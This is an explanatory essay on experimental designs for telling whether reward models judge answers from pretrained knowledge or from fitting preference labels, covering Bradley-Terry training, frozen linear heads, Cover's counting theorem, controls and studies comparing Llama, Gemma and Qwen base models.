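# Experimental designs for separating pretrained knowledge from label fitting in reward models

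## Reward models and the two sources of their judgments

A reward model is a language model that gives each answer a single score, used to predict which of two answers a rater prefers. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: developers train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A reward model can also be used as a filter, where the language model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

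Reward models often score a correct answer above a wrong one. They could have learned to do this from the very large text corpus used to pretrain the underlying language model, or from the preference labels collected later, which often comprise tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons between answers. The source matters because a reward model that draws on knowledge from the corpus may judge well on subjects the raters never covered, while one that has only picked up regularities in the raters' choices may fail there. Testing on more labels from the same raters would not reveal that failure.

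### From base model to score

Construction starts from a base model, the language model from which the reward model takes its initial weights. It has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in running text. As it processes a prompt and an answer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The activations at the last token depend on everything before it, so they can serve as a summary of the whole exchange. A language model would normally turn them into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a linear head in that place: one vector of weights, as long as the list of activations, which multiplies the list entry by entry and adds up the results. In symbols, with *h* for the last token's activations, *w* for the head, *x* for the prompt and *y* for the answer:

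r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model instead derives its score from the probability the language model assigns to the answer. The head is tiny compared with the base model. A base model with eight billion weights may have about four thousand activations per token, in which case the head has about four thousand weights. Ordinary training changes both the head and the base model, which is one reason the two sources are hard to separate afterwards.

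The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, the answer a rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. To learn from them, developers use a model of comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

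P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the prompt "Which planet has the shortest day?" and correctly chooses "Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours" over "Mercury, because it is the smallest planet". The reward model currently scores the answers at 1.5 and 0.5. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it. With a difference of 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the difference to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rater had chosen Mercury, the original scores would give that choice a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. The gradient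 on the scores would be 2.7 times as large, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome the rater did not choose.

The formula has no term for correctness, so if raters reliably chose the wrong planet, the model would learn to score the wrong planet higher. Lambert also notes that developers usually train on the preference data only once to avoid overfitting, though *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a second pass sometimes helps. With one or two passes, memorising individual pairs is less of a worry than fitting patterns that recur across many of them.

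### What a correct verdict leaves open

Suppose a finished reward model scores the Jupiter answer higher, though its training data never included the Jupiter pair. Either of two sources could produce this preference. One is pretrained knowledge, meaning information and tendencies that the base model holds before it sees the preference labels under study. The base model's activations may already have separated true statements about planets from false ones, so that the labels only set the head to reward that separation. The other is label fitting, a change in the scores caused by the particular labels in training. Raters may have tended to choose answers that contain a figure, and the Jupiter answer happens to contain one.

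This choice is too coarse, because both the labels and the base model contribute on either account. On the first account, the labels still mattered, since a head with random weights would have scored the answers arbitrarily. On the second, the base model still had to represent "contains a figure" in a form that training could use. It helps to ask three narrower questions.

If nothing in the base model's activations distinguishes right from wrong answers about planetary rotation, labels on other subjects cannot teach the reward model to tell them apart. Some label would have to supply the fact. If the activations do distinguish them, the information is available, but the reward model may not use it, since its head may score answers by length instead.

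A reward model's activations can reflect an answer's length, tone, language and formatting as well as its truth. In most preference data several of these features are correlated, so many different heads fit the labels about equally well, and training settles on one of them or on a mixture. The idea that supervision elicits knowledge rather than teaching it concerns whether the labels select truth from among these features.

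A conflict case tests whether a reward model follows its training labels or correctness, using a pair in which the answer those labels favour is wrong. If raters favoured answers with figures, for example, the pair could be the correct answer "Jupiter" and the wrong answer "Mercury, at nine hours and twelve minutes". Ordinary test pairs seldom separate the two influences, because the correct answer tends to have the features raters like. Datasets in which the chosen answer is by construction the correct one, a type Lambert describes, have the same problem. Their labels never contradict correctness in training, but correct answers may still share some incidental feature, and only a test pair that separates that feature from correctness can show what the reward model has learned to score.

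The three questions can have quite different answers for the same reward model. The model might encode the information, give it little weight, and score by answer length whenever the two conflict.

### Changing one source at a time

Either pretrained knowledge or label fitting could explain a single verdict, so researchers change one source, hold the other fixed, and compare the verdicts on the same test pairs. If only the labels change, the difference in verdicts is an effect of the labels for that base model. If only the base model changes, the difference is an effect of the base model for those labels. The effect of one source can depend heavily on the other, as a hypothetical experiment shows.

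An experimenter could train four reward models, two starting from a pretrained language model and two from the same architecture with random weights. One model of each kind trains on real preference labels, and the other trains on random labels, where a coin toss decides which answer counts as chosen. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%.

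| | Random labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | 50% | 60% |
| Pretrained model | 50% | 80% |

With random labels, the model scores at chance whether or not it is pretrained. Training on real labels raises its score to 10 points above chance without pretraining and 30 points above chance with it. The 20-point difference can't be attributed to either source alone because it appears only when pretraining and real labels are combined.

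The 30-point difference between the top left and bottom right of the table has no unique percentage split between labels and pretraining, because the split depends on which comes first. Introducing real labels first credits 10 points to the labels and 20 to pretraining, while introducing pretraining first credits all 30 to the labels. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders, giving the labels 20 points and pretraining 10, but nothing in the four accuracies favours this rule over another way of sharing credit.

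Geneticists faced this problem in the dispute over nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) distinguishes two tasks that people tend to confuse: finding which of two mutually exclusive causes produced a result, and dividing a result among causes that acted jointly. Lewontin argues that when causes act jointly, there are no separate quantities to assign to each. If two men lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid measures his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Asking whether a reward model's judgment came from pretraining or from the labels treats the two as mutually exclusive causes, when much of the time they act jointly.

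Lewontin adds that any division of variation is local, because it depends on which genotypes and environments were in the sample. The same is true of reward models. If the experimenter had used a weaker pretrained model that reached 65% with real labels, the joint part would have been 5 points instead of 20, even with identical labels.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, makes this point by contrasting differences in risk with ratios of risk. In the invented table, the joint part is 67% of the gain in percentage points and 71% in log-odds, the scale used by the Bradley-Terry loss. But no change of scale removes it, because pretraining makes no difference in one column and some difference in the other.

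There is a mechanical reason to expect interaction in real reward models. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on one pair changes the score of some other answer, under the simplifying assumption that only the head changes. With *h′* for the activations of that other answer, the change is proportional to

h′ · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The label determines which of the two answers gets the plus sign, so reversing it reverses the change in reward. The base model determines how the three sets of activations line up, and so whether what the reward model learns about one answer carries over to another with the same meaning. If the activations were scrambled, the change would no longer follow meaning. Because the label and the representation are multiplied together, the change can't be divided into a part due to each. Razin and colleagues drew their predictions from a simplified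 case, but their experiments still matched those predictions when they trained all the weights.

The same expression explains the 50% in the lower left of the table. A pretrained model with random labels may have all the knowledge it needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the plus signs are random, so the head is as likely to reward wrong answers as right ones. The 50% is an average over such runs, so it doesn't show that the model lacks this knowledge.

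Real experiments seldom fill in the whole table. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) states that reward models always require pretrained base models to be effective, and few researchers train a randomly initialised one. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) offers a partial counterpart for game-playing agents. It compared reward models that received input through the agent's own trained network with ones that received it through random projections. Accuracy generally rose with the number of comparisons, but the results with random projections had high variance. Experiments on text usually use another pretrained base model instead of an untrained one, or degraded labels instead of random ones. They measure differences between levels of a source, while the invented table compares its presence with its absence.

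### Base models that already carry labels

The "pretrained" models that researchers usually pick as base models have been trained on more than raw text. After pretraining, most published models go through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on example answers to instructions, and many then go through preference training. All six language models in the main comparison by Razin and colleagues were instruction-tuned. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built reward models on 40 different chat models. If an experimenter holds the new labels fixed and finds that the base model matters, the effect may therefore come from labels someone else used earlier to train that model.

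Ahrabian and colleagues also measured how large this effect can be. They trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from versions of Llama-3.1-8B taken from different stages of training. On RewardBench, a test of roughly 3,000 preference pairs, the reward model built on the pretrained-only version scored 72.9. The one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2, and the one built on the end-of-instruction-tuning checkpoint of Tulu 3, an openly documented variant, scored 84.2. Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned version instead of the pretrained one raised accuracy on safety pairs from 64.7% to 84.6%, but on easy chat pairs only from 93.9% to 95.3%. The 20-point gain on safety seems much more likely to come from earlier training on refusals than from web text.

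The Tulu checkpoint with the highest score had not gone through its own preference training, and the alignment stages that followed lowered performance by 3 to 5%. So earlier preference labels are only part of the confound. Example answers that developers selected or wrote also reflect their judgments. Instruction tuning also does not always help. Cheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, which is only pretrained, with Alpaca-7B, the same model after tuning on 52,000 examples generated by a version of GPT-3. With everything else fixed, the reward model from Alpaca did worse on all the test sets. They suggest this may be because Alpaca had overfitted to the GPT-3 text.

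The remedy is to run the comparison on pretrained-only versions too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data differ measurably depending on their base model. They started their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions, but traced the same difference back to the pretrained-only ones. Without such a check, "pretrained knowledge" means whatever the base model learned before training on the labels under study, including what it learned from earlier labels.

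### Testing near the labels and far from them

Every design also needs test pairs, and their origin affects what a result can mean. An in-distribution test uses pairs held back from the dataset that supplied the training labels, so the prompts, answers and raters are of the same sort. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs that differ from the training data, such as in wording or subject. In-distribution accuracy reveals little about the source of a judgment, because any pattern that raters followed in the training pairs, such as a preference for answers with figures, will also appear in the held-back pairs.

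Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on general chat preferences. The models' accuracy was 75.2% on held-out pairs, 66.5% when the test answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, which left their meaning roughly intact, and 62.1% on mathematics and code. The drop from 75.2% to 66.5% suggests that part of the in-distribution score depended on wording. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because base models of one to eight billion parameters probably handle French less well than English.

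They then trained reward models from the same six base models on mathematics. These scored 97.1% on held-back problems and 98.8% on mathematics pairs from another benchmark, but 50.5% on chat and code, about what guessing would score. The base models probably did hold something useful about chat answers, because training on a set of chat labels had brought them to 75.2% in the first experiment. The mathematics labels did not select features that work for chat. Neither accuracy shows whether the chat labels selected those features or taught them.

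"Out of distribution" here is relative to the preference labels, so a test pair far from them may still be close to the pretraining text. Success on subjects the labels didn't cover therefore suggests that the reward model is drawing on its base model. However, the base model may have seen the test questions themselves, along with their answers. *RewardBench 2* reduces this risk by using previously unseen prompts from real users for about 70% of the benchmark. In most of its categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Guessing earns 25%, so a score of 50% is well above chance, unlike 50% on pairs.

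## Training only a linear head on a frozen base model

An experimenter can freeze the base model's weights and train only the linear head, so that the preference labels affect how the activations are combined into a score but not the activations themselves. Many researchers freeze the base model, then called a frozen backbone, just to save money, since a head has only a few thousand weights. The design also tests whether the base model's activations already distinguish the answers that raters prefer from the ones they reject.

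### Fitting the head

The experimenter runs every prompt and answer through the base model once and saves the last token's activations. For each preference pair, the experimenter subtracts one list from the other:

δ = h_chosen − h_rejected

The score difference is then w · δ, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−w·δ)). Finding the head *w* with the lowest average loss is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Razin and colleagues note that every outcome in this regression is a "yes". The sign of δ encodes the rater's choice, so swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns δ into −δ.

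Suppose the activations had only two entries, (0.9, 0.3) for the Jupiter answer and (0.2, 0.5) for the Mercury answer. If the rater chose Jupiter, δ is (0.7, −0.2). A head with weights (2, 1) then gives a score difference of 1.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.77 for that choice. If the rater chose Mercury, δ is (−0.7, 0.2), and the same head gives that choice a probability of 0.23.

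The regression must have no intercept, the constant that statistical software usually adds to the weighted sum. Because every outcome is a "yes", a large enough constant would predict all of them perfectly, regardless of the activations. A constant inside the head itself is harmless because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The base model is frozen, so training the head on preference labels does not change the model's activations for the test answers. If the head ranks new pairs correctly more often than chance, some direction in the activations already separated preferred answers from rejected ones; that is, the information was linearly readable. If the frozen model was instruction-tuned, earlier labels may have helped put that information there.

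### How many labels a head can fit by brute force

Accuracy has to be measured on new pairs, because a head can fit many training labels unrelated to the content of the answers. To fit all *n* training pairs, it must satisfy w · δ > 0 for each, which gives *n* inequalities in *d* unknowns, where *d* is the number of activations. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2^n possible labellings have a solution. The result, usually called Cover's theorem, assumes general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of the differences δ are linearly independent.

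Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Write C(n, d) for the number of labellings that a head can fit, and add one more pair. Take any labelling of the old pairs that some head fits. If one of the heads that fit it gives the new pair a score difference of exactly zero, a tiny tilt in either direction makes the difference positive or negative, so both labels are possible for the new pair. Otherwise only one label is. Forcing the difference to be zero uses up one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) of the old labellings allow both labels. This gives

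C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

which has the solution

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

With two activation dimensions, a linear head can fit all 4 labellings of two pairs, 6 of the 8 labellings of three pairs, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four pairs. In general, with *d* dimensions and *n* pairs, the fraction of labellings it can fit, C(n, d) / 2^n, equals the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is 1 when *n* is at most *d*, so the linear head can fit any labelling, and it falls to exactly one half, by symmetry, when *n* is 2d.

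When d = 2,048, a common width for models with one or two billion parameters, a head can fit every possible labelling of 1,000 pairs, including a random one. With 8,000 pairs, it can fit only about 1 in 10^434 labellings, which is the chance of getting fewer than 2,048 heads in 7,999 coin tosses. The fraction drops abruptly between these two sizes, from 99.9% at 3,900 pairs to about 0.1% at 4,300.

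Even with 8,000 training pairs, training accuracy overstates the head's accuracy on new pairs, because the head can fit many random labels, though not all of them. In a least-squares fit, each label has an average weight of d/n, here 0.26, in its own prediction, so the head can match about 72% of random training labels.

Cover also asked whether fitting the training labels determines which answer a head prefers in a new pair. With 1,000 pairs and 2,048 dimensions, it never does. For any new pair in general position, some heads that fit all 1,000 labels prefer one answer and some prefer the other. With 8,000 pairs, the preference is still undetermined about a third of the time, averaged over the labellings that a head can fit. Cover's calculation ignores the clustering of similar patterns and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the two groups. If a head trained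 on 1,000 pairs does well on new ones, it must be because of these omitted factors, especially how the base model has arranged the activations. Held-out accuracy, unlike training accuracy, is therefore evidence about the base model.

The feature dimension *d* sets an upper limit on how many labellings a linear head can fit. Cover's theorem assumes that the points are in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, but notes that when the points lie in a subspace, the theorem applies with the subspace's smaller dimension. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) adds that a linear boundary always produces fewer labellings when general position fails. If the feature differences between answers spanned only 500 dimensions, a head could fit at most half of the possible labellings of 1,000 pairs.

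Requiring related points to share a label also lowers the limit. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) extended the count to points in groups whose members must share a label, as a pair of answers and its paraphrase should. For groups of two points with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the paper's formula puts the halfway point at about 1.26d groups, instead of 2d single points. At 2,048 dimensions, that is roughly 2,600 groups instead of 4,096 single points.

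*OR Else* (2026), a paper on training language models with reward models, put a nonlinear network with about a million weights on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. It trained the network for three passes over 8,000 pairs and reported 60–61% accuracy on those same pairs. A network that large could in principle memorise the labels, so its held-out accuracy could still be 50%.

A head trained on too few labels can also miss information that the base model's activations contain. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, point out that the error in estimating the head grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of activations per token and n is the number of labelled pairs. They froze the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 activations per token, and trained heads on 800 to 3,200 pairs. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which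 pushes most of them to zero, raised test accuracy by at least 3%. On one dataset, the penalised head kept about 4.5% of its weights (roughly 90) with 800 pairs and 7.5% (roughly 150) with 3,200. The activations were the same with and without the penalty, so the unpenalised head's lower accuracy came from the fitting.

### Frozen against fully trained

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared a frozen backbone with ordinary reward-model training on the same labels. Their base model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, which also has 2,048 activations per token. For the "fully trained" model, they trained the head together with LoRA adapters, small matrices that change how the backbone's layers behave without updating all its original weights. The in-distribution test uses held-out pairs from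 the training collection, Unified-Feedback. The out-of-distribution tests are HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chat answers.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
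| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone raised the score on the in-distribution test by 3.9 points, lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 and made no real difference on MT-Bench. This pattern would be expected if training the backbone mostly helped the model fit the habits of particular raters. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to distortion of the pretrained features, an effect that earlier work had found in computer vision. The head starts with random weights, so its first gradients push the backbone's activations in arbitrary directions, which damages features that the training pairs don't exercise. As evidence, they trained a version that also had to keep its ability to generate text. It scored 69.0, 71.9 and 69.8 on the three tests, better than both the frozen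 and the ordinarily trained model. The evidence for distortion is still thin, because HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, and a loss of 3.7 points amounts to about eight of them.

They add that the ordering can reverse when the dataset is large enough, as it did in their larger runs. With 400,000 pairs, the trained backbone leads by 8.3, 7.0 and 1.7 points. Since it leads on prompts and raters from outside the training collection too, at least part of its gain comes from learning more than the original raters' habits.

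Fifty times as many labels raised the frozen model's in-distribution score only from 62.2 to 63.8. At 400,000 pairs there are almost 200 for every weight in a linear head, so a shortage of labels can't be what limits it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model's features alone are insufficient for effective preference learning. That may be too strong, since they tried only one way of predicting preferences from those features. They list a single learning rate, 0.00001, for all their reward models in these runs, which may be too low for a head trained from a random start. They also describe the frozen model's head as nonlinear in the main text but list a linear head for all the baselines in their implementation notes.

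### A frozen vision-language model

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, got much better results from a frozen backbone by changing the layer and the training pairs. They used instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They trained without human preference labels, as researchers had already done with text reward models. The chosen answer in each pair is a caption from the web, and the rejected one is usually a corrupted copy, for example with a red fence turned blue. The head takes as input the activations averaged over all the answer's tokens.

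A language model computes activations at each layer, and a head can use those from any layer. Li and colleagues used labelled data only to choose the layer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head from the last layer to one six layers lower raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. That benchmark had also guided the choice of layer, so the gain is probably overstated. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used to choose the layer, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.0% overall, and from 70.0% to 77.4% on pairs that test for hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. Ranking answers by the probability the model gives them, with no training, scored 50.7% on the same five Multimodal RewardBench categories, so the activations evidently contained information that the answers' probabilities did not reflect.

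They then used the 2-billion-parameter model to train two heads on different parts of the same collection of damaged captions. One head trained on the edits that CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, registered most strongly, and the other on those it registered least. The two heads scored almost the same on the five categories, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, at 72.0% and 78.4%. The head that did worse on hallucination did better on reasoning, by 63.4% to 56.8%.

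Both heads had the same frozen activations available, so the base model can't account for the difference. The training pairs do. With a penalty on the squared weights, the best head is proportional to a weighted average of the training differences:

w ∝ average of [ P(wrong order) × δ ]

P(wrong order) is the probability the head gives to the incorrect ranking of that pair. Pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence contribute little, and the rest move the head towards their own δ. Training on different pairs gives a different average, and so a different direction for the head, even when the backbone is identical. Li and colleagues' optimiser doesn't minimise exactly this penalised loss, but the two heads diverged as the formula suggests.

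Freezing the base model limits label fitting but doesn't eliminate it. The labels still select a direction for the reward, but only from those available in the base model's representations. This holds even without human raters, because ranking an original caption above a damaged one also labels them.

A linear head can score poorly because its training pairs were badly chosen, even when the backbone has the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained a head on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset with preferences from AI models. It scored 57.7% on the whole of Multimodal RewardBench, while fine-tuning the backbone on the same pairs gave 68.6%. But a head trained on 15,000 damaged captions reached 68.2% with the backbone frozen. Most of what the benchmark required was therefore already linearly readable, and the 11-point gap is not good evidence that the labels taught the backbone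 something new. The captions were longer than the RLAIF-V answers, so the comparison matches the number of pairs but not the amount of text.

### Controls

A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words and text lengths, and a head might predict preferences from those differences alone. The experimenter should therefore fit a second head to a randomly initialised copy of the backbone. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence of something learned in pretraining.

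When the head is trained on shuffled labels, its training accuracy measures how much it can fit when the labels carry no information, without assuming that the data are in general position. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test pairs should average 50% over many shuffles, and the spread shows how far the accuracy of a meaningless direction can differ from 50% by chance.

These experiments also need a separate length baseline, such as a regression on only the difference in word count. In the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, Li and colleagues' main head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8%, while the head trained the same way on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. They attribute both results to length. In repeated runs, the correlation between the head's score and answer length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger. Someone who tested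 only the smaller model might have concluded that it had near-perfect knowledge of safety.

The experimenter should also try several layers. Li and colleagues found that the best one was 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a language model that generates answers: at deeper layers, activations within a preference class became steadily more similar relative to activations from different classes. The two findings may be compatible, since the second study measured similarity rather than the accuracy of a head, but no layer, including the last, is a safe default. Choosing the best layer is itself a form of fitting, so it should be done on labelled pairs that are not used in the final test.

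### When the head fails, and when it succeeds

A linear head can fail even when the base model holds the information it needs, if that information is not stored linearly. Suppose every prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and one activation is +1 when the answer being scored is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". A second activation encodes the correct answer in the same way. Their product is +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. But the second activation depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in δ, the difference between the two answers' activations. The head can then use only which answer is "yes", and if "yes" is correct for half of the prompts, no linear head can exceed 50% accuracy. A nonlinear head could, but it would be doing some of the reasoning itself, so its success would be weaker evidence of what the base model had worked out.

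Li and colleagues also found that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% on a third benchmark, MMRB2, when asked to compare answers in words, while the linear head on its frozen activations scored 59.9%. The model could use knowledge that the head did not extract, so the accuracy of a linear head on a frozen model is best treated as a lower bound on what the base model knows.

When a linear head on a frozen base model succeeds, it shows that the information was available in the base model's activations, but a fully trained reward model can change those activations and may come to rely on something else. Full training often reaches higher accuracy (82% against 72% for linear probes in one test of correctness), so it must be using something that the linear head does not. It may also stop using information that the linear head used. In the runs by Yang and colleagues with 8,000 pairs, the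 fully trained model did worse on HHH-Alignment than the frozen one, although both started from the same activations.

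## Changing the base model while keeping the labels fixed

Training a linear head on a frozen backbone shows what the head can extract from one base model, but ordinary reward-model training also changes the backbone. To measure how much the base model still matters after ordinary training, an experimenter can do this training on two different base models, using the same preference pairs, loss and settings. Because the labels are identical, they alone cannot explain a lasting difference in how the two reward models rank responses.

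When reward models trained on the same labels give different verdicts, the difference may not come from the base model alone, because the labels and base model interact. One base model may already have had a tendency toward its verdicts, or the difference may arise only when training fits the same labels to different activations.

Chance can also produce a difference. The head starts from random weights and the pairs arrive in random order, so two reward models with the same base model and the same labels will still score some answers differently. A difference between base models is evidence that the base model matters only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs with the same base model.

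### Ranking every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared reward models without choosing test answers in advance. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the scores into a complete ranking of one-token answers. This exhaustive token search takes about 128,000 evaluations for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2.

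Two of the ten public reward models searched came from one developer, who had trained both on the same preference data. Variants of "love" ranked near the top for the Gemma-based model, and variants of "freedom" did for the Llama-based one.

Across all ten reward models, sharing a base model on its own explained about 27% of the variance in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. In a joint regression with closeness in rank on the RewardBench leaderboard, the coefficient for sharing a base model fell to 0.05, against 0.69 for closeness in rank. The regression provides little basis for separating the two effects, because models close in rank usually had the same base model. The three largest Gemma-based models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, and all six Llama-based models fell between 10 and 20.

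In 2026, Christian and colleagues replaced the informal reading of top words with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, forming and keeping relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They scored 263 of these words, instead of the whole vocabulary, as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording.

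For the question about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that gave agency words high scores regardless of the question would have ranked them high both times. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and two normal distributions that far apart still overlap by more than 80%. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

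The results were less clear for a second word list, which covers five moral themes. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive prompts, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed under the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly, largely regardless of the prompt.

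### Tracing the split back to the language models

The ten public models differ in size, developer and training data as well as in base model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the base model's effect. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same split in the language models before any reward training, by comparing the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the split, including the reversal for negative prompts, so instruction tuning did not create it. Tuning may have sharpened the difference, since the statistic for the interaction was somewhat smaller in the pretrained-only pair (F = 43.2, against 58.3).

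The mathematics of RLHF offers another way to compare two language models. In the standard form of RLHF, which penalises drift from the starting model, the ideal result of training a model π₁ on a reward r is a model π₂ with

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

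The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect how answers rank. The formula applies to almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. One can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, and which words it would favour.

Used directly, the formula mostly picks out irrelevant tokens with tiny probabilities. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.8. Christian and colleagues multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the first token a score near zero and the second a score of 0.63. To check this measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words, including "duty" and "obedience", and the measure ranked all ten highest.

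For the unmodified instruction-tuned models, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting token, and "Love" was second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap tended to widen as either model got larger.

### How far preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both with the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes over the data, and the same learning rate and batch size. For one pair of runs, they used about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork collection. For the others, they used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from Unified-Feedback, which does not overlap with Skywork. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive search on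 the saved copies.

In the Skywork runs the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four and then stayed about the same until the end, at step 9,578. The two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "accuracy". This label fitting reduced the influence of the base model without removing it. The rankings were still changing during the plateau. At step 4,000 the Llama-based model's ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.75 with its final one, so roughly one in eight pairs of tokens had yet to change order.

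The gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with larger training sets, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. The source of the pairs made little difference. But every run made two passes over its training set, so more pairs also meant more training steps, from about 1,600 for the smallest set to 13,000 for the largest. The runs therefore can't show whether the additional labels or the additional steps narrowed the gap. Each condition also had only one trained model, so the size of the chance variation is unknown.

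The estimate does not hold for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its reward model had a stronger tilt towards communion than Gemma's. The tilt did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. A gap between Qwen and Llama remained after 106,000 pairs.

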